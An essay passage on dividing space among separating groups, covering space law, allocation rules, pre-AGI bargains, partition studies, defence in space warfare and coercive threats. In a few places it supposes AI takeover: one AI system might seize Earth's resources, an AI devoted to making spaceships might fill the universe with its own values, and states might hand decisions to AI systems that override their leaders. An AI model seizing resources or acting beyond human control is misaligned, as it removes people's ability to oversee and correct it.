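No country could lawfully give a group its own planet today. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits "national appropriation" of the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, use or occupation. Article I gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. This access alone would defeat most plans for separation, because the residents couldn't keep anyone out. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, counted 113 parties to the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China.

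A settlement could still have laws. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard. A base on Mars would be legally much like a seastead under a country's flag, with no territory outside its walls.

Some advocates of private settlement think Article II leaves private owners free to claim land. Rand Simberg of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that it bans only *national* appropriation. According to *Star Wars* (2025), a report by the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, the treaty was usually read until recently as banning all appropriation, since private property depends on a state to guarantee it. That seems the better reading for anyone planning a settlement, because a title to a crater is worth little unless some government will evict trespassers, and a government that did so would be treating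 the crater as its own.

Governments have been more willing to let firms own what they dig up. The United States passed a law allowing this in 2015, followed by Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. This right is usually compared to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches but not the water. The Stimson Center doubts that such laws fit the treaty, because a right to extract implies ownership or a licence. The comparison also fails for small solid objects, because a firm that removes all the metal from an asteroid has taken the asteroid, even if it never owned it.

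The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020, are principles for civil space exploration that support the American position. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't "inherently" national appropriation. The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a mine or base where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid interfering. The zones are meant to be temporary and to respect free access. Common Wealth nevertheless regards them as a form of exclusion, which is a reasonable view on the Moon because water there is concentrated at the poles. A company with a long-running mine in the right crater, and a safety zone around it, would have most of the advantages of owning the place. The Stimson Center sees no clear legal basis for deciding between American and Chinese bases if they claimed overlapping areas.

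Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 19 October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). But the Accords are still non-binding, don't amend the 1967 treaty and create no enforcement body, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out. China and Russia had declined to join when the Stimson Center examined the Accords.

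Talks at the United Nations include more of the countries that matter, but they are slow. A working group of the UN's space committee is partway through a five-year effort to agree on principles for space resources. Its 2025 draft, UNOOSA's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA*, separates ideas on which members seemed to share a general understanding from other possible additions. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) describes wide support in principle for environmental protection and fairness to future generations, but continuing disagreement over how to achieve either.

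In 2026 the group agreed to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and to hold up to six more meetings before the next annual session, according to the United Nations transcript of that year's session, *Outer Space*. The first meeting was due on 24 September, and Ünüvar (2026) published a legal commentary, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, to coincide with it. The drafts contain *recommended* principles, so adopting all of them wouldn't give anyone title to a planet.

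### The case for keeping space a commons

Common Wealth describes space as one of the last things humanity holds in common, along with Antarctica and the deep sea, and wants to keep it that way. It argues that private ownership would transfer space to a few companies and billionaires who are already too powerful, and leave countries without rockets with nothing. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to prevent this. It called the Moon's resources a common heritage and required an international regime to manage them and share the benefits. But American space enthusiasts campaigned against it, no major space power ratified it, and only 17 countries belong to it.

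Supporters of private property reply that people neglect resources nobody owns, and that no company will pay the enormous cost of going to space unless it can keep the proceeds. Fisheries give the first claim some support, since boats fished less intensively where rights were secure. But governments received those rights and could limit the catch for the public's benefit, so the evidence supports having a manager more than having a private owner.

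The present rules provide neither a commons nor a home for each group. If nobody may own a place in space but anybody may own what they remove from it, space is an open-access resource, like a fishery where anyone may fish. That is a poor outcome for people who want either arrangement.

Rebecca Lowe's 2022 paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, proposes something in between, in which an international committee would rent out plots of lunar land for limited periods to people who showed they could improve them. The rent could fund public purposes, and a tenant who left the land idle could lose it. This would suit a mine better than a community, because a group that left Earth to protect its way of life would have the same worry as the residents of Próspera, that its landlord might change the terms.

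### Five rules for dividing space

If governments allowed territories, they would need a rule for who gets what. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that deciding in advance how to allocate property could help avoid the worst outcomes.

The choice of rule greatly affects how much each group gets. Suppose the world has 100 people and 1,000 star systems to divide. Five people, the leaders, own 40% of the wealth and have the fastest ships. A middle group of 25 owns 45%, and the remaining 70 own 15%. Wealth stands in for power, and in the auction everyone bids the same fraction of their wealth.

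| Rule | Leaders | Middle | Remaining 70 | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Speed |
| Equal shares per person | 50 | 250 | 700 | Numbers |
| Shares by present power | 400 | 450 | 150 | Strength on the day of the count |
| Auction | 400 | 450 | 150 | Wealth, and willingness to spend it |
| Lottery, one ticket each | 50 on average | 250 on average | 700 on average | Luck |

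**First claim** is what happens if nobody agrees on anything else. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay by MacAskill, calls it "seizers keepers" and describes it as reasonably likely. It rewards people for paying the cost of the journey, but also for setting off before they should. On 22 April 1889, the American government opened land in Oklahoma that it had acquired from Native American nations, and whoever reached a plot first after noon could claim it. Some settlers, who became known as Sooners, sneaked in early and hid until the start.

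Equal shares, which look like the fairest division, require deciding who counts. Future generations can't collect their share, and a digital person might be able to make a thousand copies of itself just before the count. A register of people alive on a certain date would stop the copying but leave out everyone born later. The shares may also not stay equal. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little to a small group of insiders. A ban on selling would have prevented that, but a similar ban in space would also prevent the trades that let the utilitarians have their extra galaxies.

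Dividing space according to each group's current power has little moral justification. It is more stable, however, because the strongest groups have less to gain by breaking a deal that already reflects their strength. But if everyone knows in advance when power will be measured, groups will spend the years before then building up theirs.

**An auction** makes groups reveal what they care about, because money spent on one star system can't buy another. Governments have sold radio frequencies this way. People treated the idea as a joke when it was first seriously proposed, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions. The obvious objection is that the rich win, though sharing the proceeds equally would partly answer it. If bids in the example total 100, the leaders pay 40 and get 5 back, while the remaining 70 people pay 15 and receive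 70, so those 70 end up with fewer stars but much more money.

**A lottery** gives nobody a reason to race, arm or get rich first. Oklahoma switched to one for allocating land in 1901, when more than 160,000 people applied for about 13,000 plots. On average, a lottery gives each group as much as equal shares would, but the risk is very different. A group that always wants more galaxies may not mind a one-in-ten chance of ten times as many, but a group that wants one safe home would strongly object.

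These rules could be combined by first giving each group a modest home territory that it can't sell, then auctioning everything else. The home territories would take up very little of the total, and they would satisfy most of the groups whose wants are limited. Forethought similarly thinks that giving even a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied moral views could bring about a nearly ideal future by the standards of many of those views. Groups would probably argue most bitterly over the Solar System, which is the only territory anyone can reach soon and the only one with any history.

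### Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will lead

People buy fire insurance before they know whether they will have a fire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries that don't yet know which of them will dominate.

In one example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive lead through advanced AI and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each puts its own chance of winning at 50%. With a deal, they get 5,000 each.

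Both countries care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of a holding is its base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit. The gamble is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while the deal offers each country 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

If a country's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p*, and a guaranteed amount of 10 to the power of 4*p* would be just as good. As one country pulls ahead, the terms it will accept change.

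| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

An even split remains possible until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%. Above that, the leader wants more than half, and once it is certain to win, no deal is possible.

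The result depends heavily on the logarithm. If each country wanted as many units as possible, the 50% gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the deal. Early agreement therefore appeals most to governments that would be content with far less than everything. Dividing the galaxies would also satisfy these groups most easily, so both arguments depend on groups having such modest wants.

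The example also divides the future between two countries that together have roughly a fifth of the world's people. Forethought correctly argues that such deals would keep power less concentrated than if one country took everything. But the rest of humanity would have good reason to object to a treaty that left them out, and they would be in a much better position to object before it was signed.

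#### Keeping the promise

A country that has pulled ahead will want to break the deal, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought considers several remedies:

- The parties could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, as long as each can see what the other is doing. Arms control treaties have relied on satellites and inspections for this.
- They could agree on a limited period first. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. The danger is that each side races to be stronger by the time of the review.
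- Each could hand part of its own decision-making to AI systems that will carry out the agreement even if its leaders change their minds.
- They could jointly build an enforcer stronger than either of them, though whoever captured it would have everything.

Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture could work, but it also ranks deals between great powers as the hardest to achieve. Only the first remedy has much of a track record, and that record comes from treaties limiting weapons that, unlike software, were large, slow to build and visible from orbit.

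#### The risk of signing too soon

Individuals could make early deals too. Annie, who doesn't mind risk, might guarantee Bob a modest income in return for part of any fortune he makes if governments start selling stars. If the stars will be auctioned, Annie and Bob can put money aside now with someone they both trust. If the government will give "star credits" to all its citizens, they would have to promise wealth they don't yet own, and courts in countries such as Britain and the United States generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If space stays collectively owned, they could trade only their political influence.

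Forethought's main doubt about all these deals is that people may sign before they understand what they are giving away. Someone who can't imagine wanting more than a house and a garden might sell a galaxy for a holiday, then later think of many uses for the galaxy. Unlike someone who merely loses a bet, this person would have made a mistake even given what they could have known at the time. They might also have no way to earn the wealth back once AI does most of the work.

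Possible protections include a test of understanding, a way to cancel deals that were clearly foolish from the start, and a rule that nobody may stake more than, say, 10% of their future claim. Forethought doesn't think any of these is completely reliable, and would allow the safest deals first. The cap seems the most dependable, because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge who is wise. It would also limit the benefit, since a 10% deal between two great powers would leave them fighting over the other 90%.

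### Holding back early claims

An easier step is to agree to leave most resources in space unclaimed for now. The Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, so one country or company could turn a short technological lead into a permanent one by collecting the rest first. Forethought suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, either by banning claims on certain resources outright or by requiring many countries to approve each claim. Such rules could take effect only when needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. A new space law or treaty could also require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System, except for science.

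*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a summary of MacAskill's proposals, suggests pushing for a shared understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that would in practice prevent anyone from grabbing resources. The major powers have already joined the treaty, but the United States has spent a decade moving towards the opposite understanding.

Temporary rules might be easier to agree on than permanent ones. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and knowing that these would expire helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on a permanent agreement started five years later, and it took effect four years after that. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years so that one generation could not bind the next.

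The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but waiting a century would lose well under a millionth of them. The larger drawback of waiting is that people who want to leave soon would have to keep sharing one planet with everyone else until the negotiations finished. MacAskill also admits in his essay that the people who could negotiate such rules aren't taking them seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years.

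### How exit can be closed

A right to a distant galaxy is worthless to a group that can't leave the Solar System. Competition for control of the future could end at any of three stages, and the first two come before anyone settles another star.

In the first stage, on Earth, one country, company or AI system might come to control the planet's resources, perhaps by using machines that build copies of themselves. Everyone else would then need its permission to go anywhere.

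If nobody wins on Earth, the next contest is over the Sun's energy. A swarm of solar collectors can power the factories that make more collectors, so an early start compounds. If the number of collectors doubles every year, a rival who begins five years late needs to start with 32 times as many as the first group did to draw level. Whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy could probably stop others from launching starships, or outbid them for everything they needed to build them.

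The third stage is the galaxy. A single winner is less likely at this stage because there are so many stars and several groups may already be on their way to them.

It is uncertain how much the second stage matters. Growth on Earth might be so fast that somebody wins before space industry becomes significant. A five-year head start may also be unrealistic, because every power with the necessary technology would know what it would lose by waiting and would start at once. The technology also doesn't exist yet. But if the contest does reach the second stage, the groups with claims to other galaxies will be like landlocked countries, which depend on their neighbours for a route to the sea. A fair division would have to give them a right of passage through the Solar System and enough of the Sun's energy to use it.

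Whoever leaves Earth first might also try to stop others from following, for example by deliberately filling the space around the planet with debris. This would probably not prevent launches except under worst-case assumptions, although it could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites. Better shielding and closer inspection of cargo would reduce the danger further. Accidental collisions, even a runaway chain of them, would not create nearly enough debris to trap anyone on Earth. Other ways of denying access to space might work better, so a group planning to leave later shouldn't assume that it will still be able to.

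Governments already have a much simpler way to block departure. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise what their citizens do in space, so a private group can't lawfully launch a ship without some government's permission. The clause that would make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement would give other governments a say too. It would restrain a company trying to seize a thousand stars, but it could also stop an unpopular minority from leaving to settle one. Forethought warns that majorities may ban things they value little but minorities value highly, and departure could easily be one of them. Minorities therefore have a strong interest in making sure that any agreement that asks everyone to wait includes their right to leave and the date it begins.

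## Protecting a territory from its neighbours

Every form of separation leaves other people outside the boundary, and some of them may want what is inside. The governments that closed down seasteads barely had to fight. The outcome of a serious attack would depend on how many resources the group had, how many its rivals were willing to use against it, and how much easier it was to hold territory than to take it.

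### How strong a small territory has to be

A territory can defend itself if

own share of resources × defence advantage ≥ share that rivals turn on it

The defence advantage is the number of units an attacker must use to overcome one unit of defence. If it is 3, a group with 10 units can hold off an attacker with up to 30. A setting is defence-dominant when this number is much larger than 1.

| Own share | Advantage needed if everyone else attacks with everything | Advantage needed if they commit a tenth |
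|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| One star system in a septillion | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A common military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to win. If that held everywhere, a group would need a quarter of all resources to be safe from everyone else combined.

Rivals seldom combine, because they also have to watch one another. This helps a group with 10% of the resources but makes little difference to a group with a single star system. If rivals used only a billionth of the resources in the rest of the reachable universe against that group, it would still need a defence advantage of 10¹⁵.

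Small territories do better against attackers who want a profit. Suppose a territory spends a tenth of what it is worth on defence, and the defence advantage is 20. Taking it would then cost an attacker twice what it is worth. This is true whatever the territory's size, so a place that couldn't survive a determined attack may still not be worth attacking. But this gives no protection from a neighbour who attacks out of fear or conviction.

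Most small countries today fail the self-defence condition, and they survive because stronger ones leave them alone or would come to their aid. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars Partition and World Order*, describes an implicit bargain that the major powers have kept since the 1950s, and compares it to an arms control agreement. Each expects that if it changes a border by force, others may do the same and leave it worse off. He warns that if major powers start partitioning weaker countries case by case, even to end civil wars, they will undermine the bargain and make every state less secure. A great power that creates an enclave by redrawing another country's border therefore weakens the norm that the enclave will rely on afterwards.

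A small preserve needs either neighbours who restrain themselves or a guarantor, someone both willing and strong enough to defend it.

### When the neighbours grow faster

A boundary that is safe today can become unsafe even if no one breaks a promise. Suppose two neighbours start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 10%. After 50 years the slower one is 4.4 times its original size and the faster one 117 times, so the faster one is about 27 times as large. If the slower one has a tenfold defence advantage, its border stops being safe after 35 years. At the same growth rates, a group that starts with 1% of all resources would need a 99-fold advantage at first and about a 2,650-fold advantage after 50 years.

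Smaller differences in growth also add up. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, output per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today. A difference in growth of about 0.7% a year is enough to widen the gap that much.

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the equation he uses for illustration, output after *t* years is

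*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the output at the start and *k* sets the pace. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of *kY*, so a bigger country grows faster.

Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, and *k* is 0.0005. The country grows by 3% a year at first and the others by 2%. After 30 years its output is 600 and theirs is 100, so its share has risen from 60% to 86%. After 33 years its output is 6,000 and theirs is 118, and its share is 98%. Four months later the equation makes its output infinite, so some physical limit has to take over before then. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

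Trade changes the argument, because countries that trade grow together as one bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other three quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution, and points out that the United States and its allies already have more than half. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output, in Davidson's example to a third for everyone. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, a country determined to dominate might consider that a small and temporary loss.

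The objection that troubles Davidson most is that countries that are behind can copy technologies that others worked hard to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop its own companies from selling to foreigners, keep out spies and hackers, and find a way to stop anyone abroad from taking a robot apart to see how it worked. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop copying. It could then make its lead permanent by seizing the Sun's energy while it was ahead.

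Others see copying as less of an obstacle. A LessWrong commenter, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to get near them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and faced no attack or severe embargo. RAND, an American research organisation, treats it as an open question whether early leads in AI erode as rivals invest and imitate, or whether a leader could entrench itself for good.

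Copying wouldn't help a community that bars AI, which would fall behind even if the leader gave its technology away.

Davidson also discusses whether a winning bloc would stay together. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody starts. But a shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could forbid part of its economy to break away. A small territory would therefore be unwise to rely on fear of this precedent to restrain its neighbours.

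### What happened after ethnic partitions

The best evidence on whether separation makes hostile groups safer comes from civil wars. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann made the best-known case for partition in 1996. He argued that war hardens ethnic identities and that people become targets because of their group. Where two groups live among each other, anything one does to protect itself looks to the other like preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Sharing power doesn't remove it, so Kaufmann concluded that an ethnic war can't end until the groups live in "defensible, mostly homogeneous regions".

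Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, objected that advocates of partition had relied on a handful of cases they had picked themselves. He listed 125 civil wars since 1944, each with more than a thousand deaths. He counted 21 that led to partition, which he defined as a change of borders together with a change in who lived where. In the following totals from his list, wars that were still going on are counted as failures.

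| | 21 wars with partition | 104 wars without |
|---|---|---|
| No war for the next two years | 16 (76%) | 77 (74%) |
| No lesser violence for the next two years | 11 (52%) | 48 (46%) |

With only 21 partitions, neither difference means much. The raw totals could also mislead if partition tends to follow the worst wars. But Sambanis's statistical tests, which accounted for other differences between the wars, didn't support the case for partition either. *Academe says “no” to partition* (2018) summarises them as finding that partition was associated with slightly more renewed ethnic war, though not significantly. Negotiated settlements, a strong government army and a long previous war were all associated with less.

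Sambanis also had a theoretical objection to partition that is close to the self-defence condition. A larger state that wants its territory back can cross the new border, and only a robust guarantee from outside will stop it. Partition can therefore fail as a peace agreement can, even though moving a border makes it look more solid.

Seven years later, Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They found that after a war between rival national movements, partition was more likely to keep the peace than a unitary state, regional autonomy or separation without legal recognition. In the abstract, which Good Authority reproduces, they argue that some institutional arrangements reinforce rival national identities and turn every grievance into a fight over who gets to decide. These arrangements can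 also give each side ways to escalate and reason to think it would win.

In *What's in a Line?*, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009) repeated the analysis, got exactly the same numbers, and showed how much the results depended on three choices.

- **What counts as peace.** Chapman and Roeder's measure was whether the two sides avoided any renewed escalation for two years, including violence short of war. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl looked only at returns to war, the effect of partition fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.
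- **Which wars to include.** The theory is about wars between national movements, but the analysis used 72 ethnic wars, of which only 39 fitted that description. With just those 39, the effect again lost its significance.
- **What counts as partition.** Chapman and Roeder counted only new sovereign states, which left seven cases: Pakistan, Israel, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Croatia and Bosnia. Sambanis's 21 also included places such as northern Cyprus, where a border exists that most of the world doesn't recognise.

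Peace failed in only one of the seven, Palestine, a success rate of 86%. One more failure would have lowered the rate to 71%, slightly below the rate for wars without partition in Sambanis's list. Eritrea could easily have been that second failure. It became independent in 1993 and went to war with Ethiopia in 1998, but the test only measures whether peace lasted two years.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl conclude that partition doesn't work in general and might work only under very limited conditions. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, since no statistical method can establish much from seven cases or even 21.

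The individual histories are more useful to someone planning a boundary. India and Pakistan have fought three wars since their partition in 1947. Pakistan and Bangladesh have fought none since they separated, but India lies between them, which makes it very hard for either to attack the other. Cyprus has had no war since 1974, when Turkish forces took the north and the two communities separated. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl attribute that partly to Turkey's military superiority and partly to NATO, which was watching both Greece and Turkey. In the last two cases, distance or a powerful outsider accounts for much of the peace that people might credit to the border.

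Both of Sambanis's studies leave out peaceful partitions, such as Czechoslovakia's in 1993, because they examine whether war recurs after a partition. A group that leaves on good terms should therefore expect better odds of avoiding war than these studies found. The evidence applies most directly to groups that separate because they already fear each other.

### War in space

If distance kept the peace between Pakistan and Bangladesh, it should do even more between stars, as the futurist Anders Sandberg argues in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*. People who spread out far enough become very hard to hit. A missile fired at a settlement on Mars, for example, would take months to arrive, and the people there could use that time to move.

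He doesn't think this applies at every scale. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are a terrible danger, and an enclave there would be in about the worst place available. Within a single solar system, several hostile parties would have trouble coexisting. At the largest scale, war becomes impossible because the expansion of the universe is carrying regions apart so fast that even a signal can't cross between them.

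A distant target gets less warning the faster the attacker travels. The defenders can't see a launch until its light reaches them, and a fast ship arrives soon after the light. The figures below are for an attack from the nearest star, four light years away.

| Speed of the attack | Journey | Warning | Energy per kilogram, compared with the slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 40 years | 36 years | 1 |
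| 50% | 8 years | 4 years | 31 |
| 99% | 4 years and 2 weeks | 15 days | 1,200 |

An attacker can therefore achieve surprise, but only by using an enormous amount of energy. Fifteen days may be enough for a spaceship to change course, but people who want to preserve the Earth can't move it out of the way, and anyone can calculate its position centuries in advance.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel put the same question to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on the long-run effects of AI, and got a less certain answer. Shulman agreed that distance favours the defender. A ship travelling near the speed of light explodes if it hits a grain of dust, and an attacker can send only a little material compared with what the defender already has there. But a star releases its energy over billions of years, and the defenders can't use most of it in time. An attacker could use a thousand years of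 one star's output to capture another, hold it for a billion years, and collect a million times the energy used in the war. So a large neighbour might gain from attacking a small one, even very inefficiently.

The defenders could respond by using up the resources the attacker wants. If they can do this quickly, for instance by collapsing their stars into black holes and extracting the energy, the attacker faces a stronger defence and wins much less. A preserve can't threaten this very convincingly, because it would have to destroy what its people separated to protect. After considering these points, Shulman said he didn't know the answer.

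Other people are more confident that space warfare favours the defender. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said in a 2025 talk that people tell him all the time that they are sure of this, and that their confidence amazes him. One commenter replied that the chance was perhaps 80%, because things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever gets to some resources first can therefore protect them with a small fraction of what they contain, unless an attacker uses far more. The commenter also gave a major counterargument, which is that the most efficient large structures in space may be too big to dodge attacks. Defenders would then have to build something less efficient, and defence would take many more resources than it seems to.

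An 80% chance of defence dominance is more reassuring for a group with a tenth of the galaxy than for a group with one planet, because defence dominance means that the defender wins "unless an attacker spends far more", and a small group is easier to outspend. Even if defenders had a thousandfold advantage, which would be overwhelming in any war people have fought, a neighbour with a few thousand star systems could still defeat a preserve that had one.

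### Fear among distant settlements

Neighbours may also attack out of fear. Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would lead to such attacks. People in different places would evolve into many species, each with its own politics and religion, and would understand one another less and less. Torres drew on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in constant fear and are always close to war. No ruler could easily keep order across distances that a message takes thousands of years to cross, so Torres expected civilisations to be always either at war or worrying about it.

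Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020) and wants people to give up on colonising space. Roy, a retired engineer who reviewed the book critically for the website Centauri Dreams, summarises its main arguments. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Settlements might fight each other as the Greek city states did, with far deadlier weapons. They might also become small tyrannies, because the authorities would have to watch everybody in case one disturbed person destroyed the air supply. The danger of tyranny applies to any enclave whose residents depend on fragile machinery, even if its neighbours are friendly.

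Roy replies that many of the technologies Deudney fears, such as genetic engineering and AI, will develop on Earth whether or not anyone leaves. He takes the weapons more seriously, writing that a space shuttle moving at 10% of the speed of light would be a planet killer. That is an exaggeration. A 100-tonne ship at that speed would hit with the energy of about 11 billion tonnes of TNT, which would be a catastrophe but is thousands of times less than the energy of the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. A ship of about a million tonnes would match the asteroid.

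The astronomer Milan Ćirković answers Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks the defenders of a star system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude, because they would see more, have their supplies at hand and be able to concentrate their forces. He also thinks attackers would gain little from plunder, since there would be a billion or more undefended stars to take instead, even if people had colonised 99% of the galaxy. He dismisses Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would require turning more than 3,000 stars the size of the Sun entirely into energy and would take tens of millions of years.

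Ćirković also points out that "space" covers very different distances. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System, and years or decades between nearby stars, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires coped with. Some of Torres's worries apply only across a whole galaxy or beyond, where messages take much longer. He adds that if diversity leads to war, people should worry more about the Earth, where diverging groups will still be within easy reach of each other. This is a strong argument for separation, at least for groups that have already grown apart.

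His least convincing argument is that beings who have left biology behind will be more peaceful, because aggression comes from natural selection and they will have escaped it. Later in the same paper he argues that an AI devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would go on to fill the universe with its own values. That is also natural selection, and it favours whoever expands fastest. The argument about undefended stars works only against attackers who would accept any star. Some will want a particular star, and others will want a neighbour gone. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares above all about preventing suffering and lives next to one that causes some. It would have a reason to attack however many empty stars there were.

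### Threats that need no invasion

A group can also lose its resources without anybody crossing its border. Christiano, discussing the limits of his strategy-stealing assumption, considers a minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets what it wants. Suppose the minority owns 1% of all resources, has a 30% chance of being able to carry out the threat, and seems willing to try. If the majority refuses, it will keep, on average, only 70% of what it has, so it would do better to hand over a quarter. The amount worth handing over depends on how dangerous the minority is, not on how much the minority owns.

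The majority would hate to see the world destroyed, and everyone knows this, so the majority can't copy this strategy. Wei Dai illustrates the problem with a small game in which two players, A and B, compete and at most one can win.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would prefer to win but would be fairly content if B won. B considers a victory for A as bad as total destruction.

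A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

To find the best moves, work backwards:

1. If the button reaches B, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B. Passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will press.
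2. A knows this. If A passes, B presses, and A can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
3. If A presses, A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If A surrenders, A gets 2 for certain.

So A surrenders at once, and B gets everything without pressing the button. Both players have the same options and odds, and A moves first, but A loses because A cares more about avoiding destruction. If B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press the button instead.

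The strategy-stealing argument assumes that the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, and in this game they don't. One participant answered that real payoffs would come close to a fixed total if people had solved alignment, at least for those who care mainly about resources in the very long run. Another reply was that better negotiation should prevent such disasters. Wei Dai pointed out that negotiation works perfectly in the game. Nobody takes any risk and nothing gets destroyed, but the more cautious player still gets the worse deal.

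Having its own territory would not protect a group from a button that destroys everything, or from weapons such as vacuum decay, which would spread at nearly the speed of light. Other threats exploit what people care about. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. Even a strong border around Bob's territory would not stop her, because she could do it within her own. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that groups might change their own nature, or bind themselves in advance, so that others would believe their threats.

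Refusing to give in to threats removes the reason for making them, if everyone believes the refusal. But some threateners won't believe it, and some will have already committed to carrying out their threats. Even a few such cases can do a great deal of harm, because many people think terrible things count for more than good things of the same size. Suppose Bob considers cruelty a hundred times as bad as an equal amount of happiness is good. If 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats against him and the other 99% go to things he values, he will still judge the result to be slightly worse than nothing.

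People who refuse on principle to make threats can lose most of their resources to people who are willing to make them, even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought thinks preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices, but it isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable. Little research on the subject is public, partly because people who study it worry that publishing could give someone ideas.

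Alice's kind of threat can work only against a group that cares about what happens outside its own territory. Many of the people who want a preserve also care about animals, strangers or future generations outside it, and a neighbour who knew that could use it against them.

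## Dangers and races that reach every territory in space

Distance delays the effects of what a neighbour does, but some would still arrive at full strength. Nothing travels faster than light, so if somebody ten light years away starts a disaster today, it can reach the Earth in ten years but no sooner.

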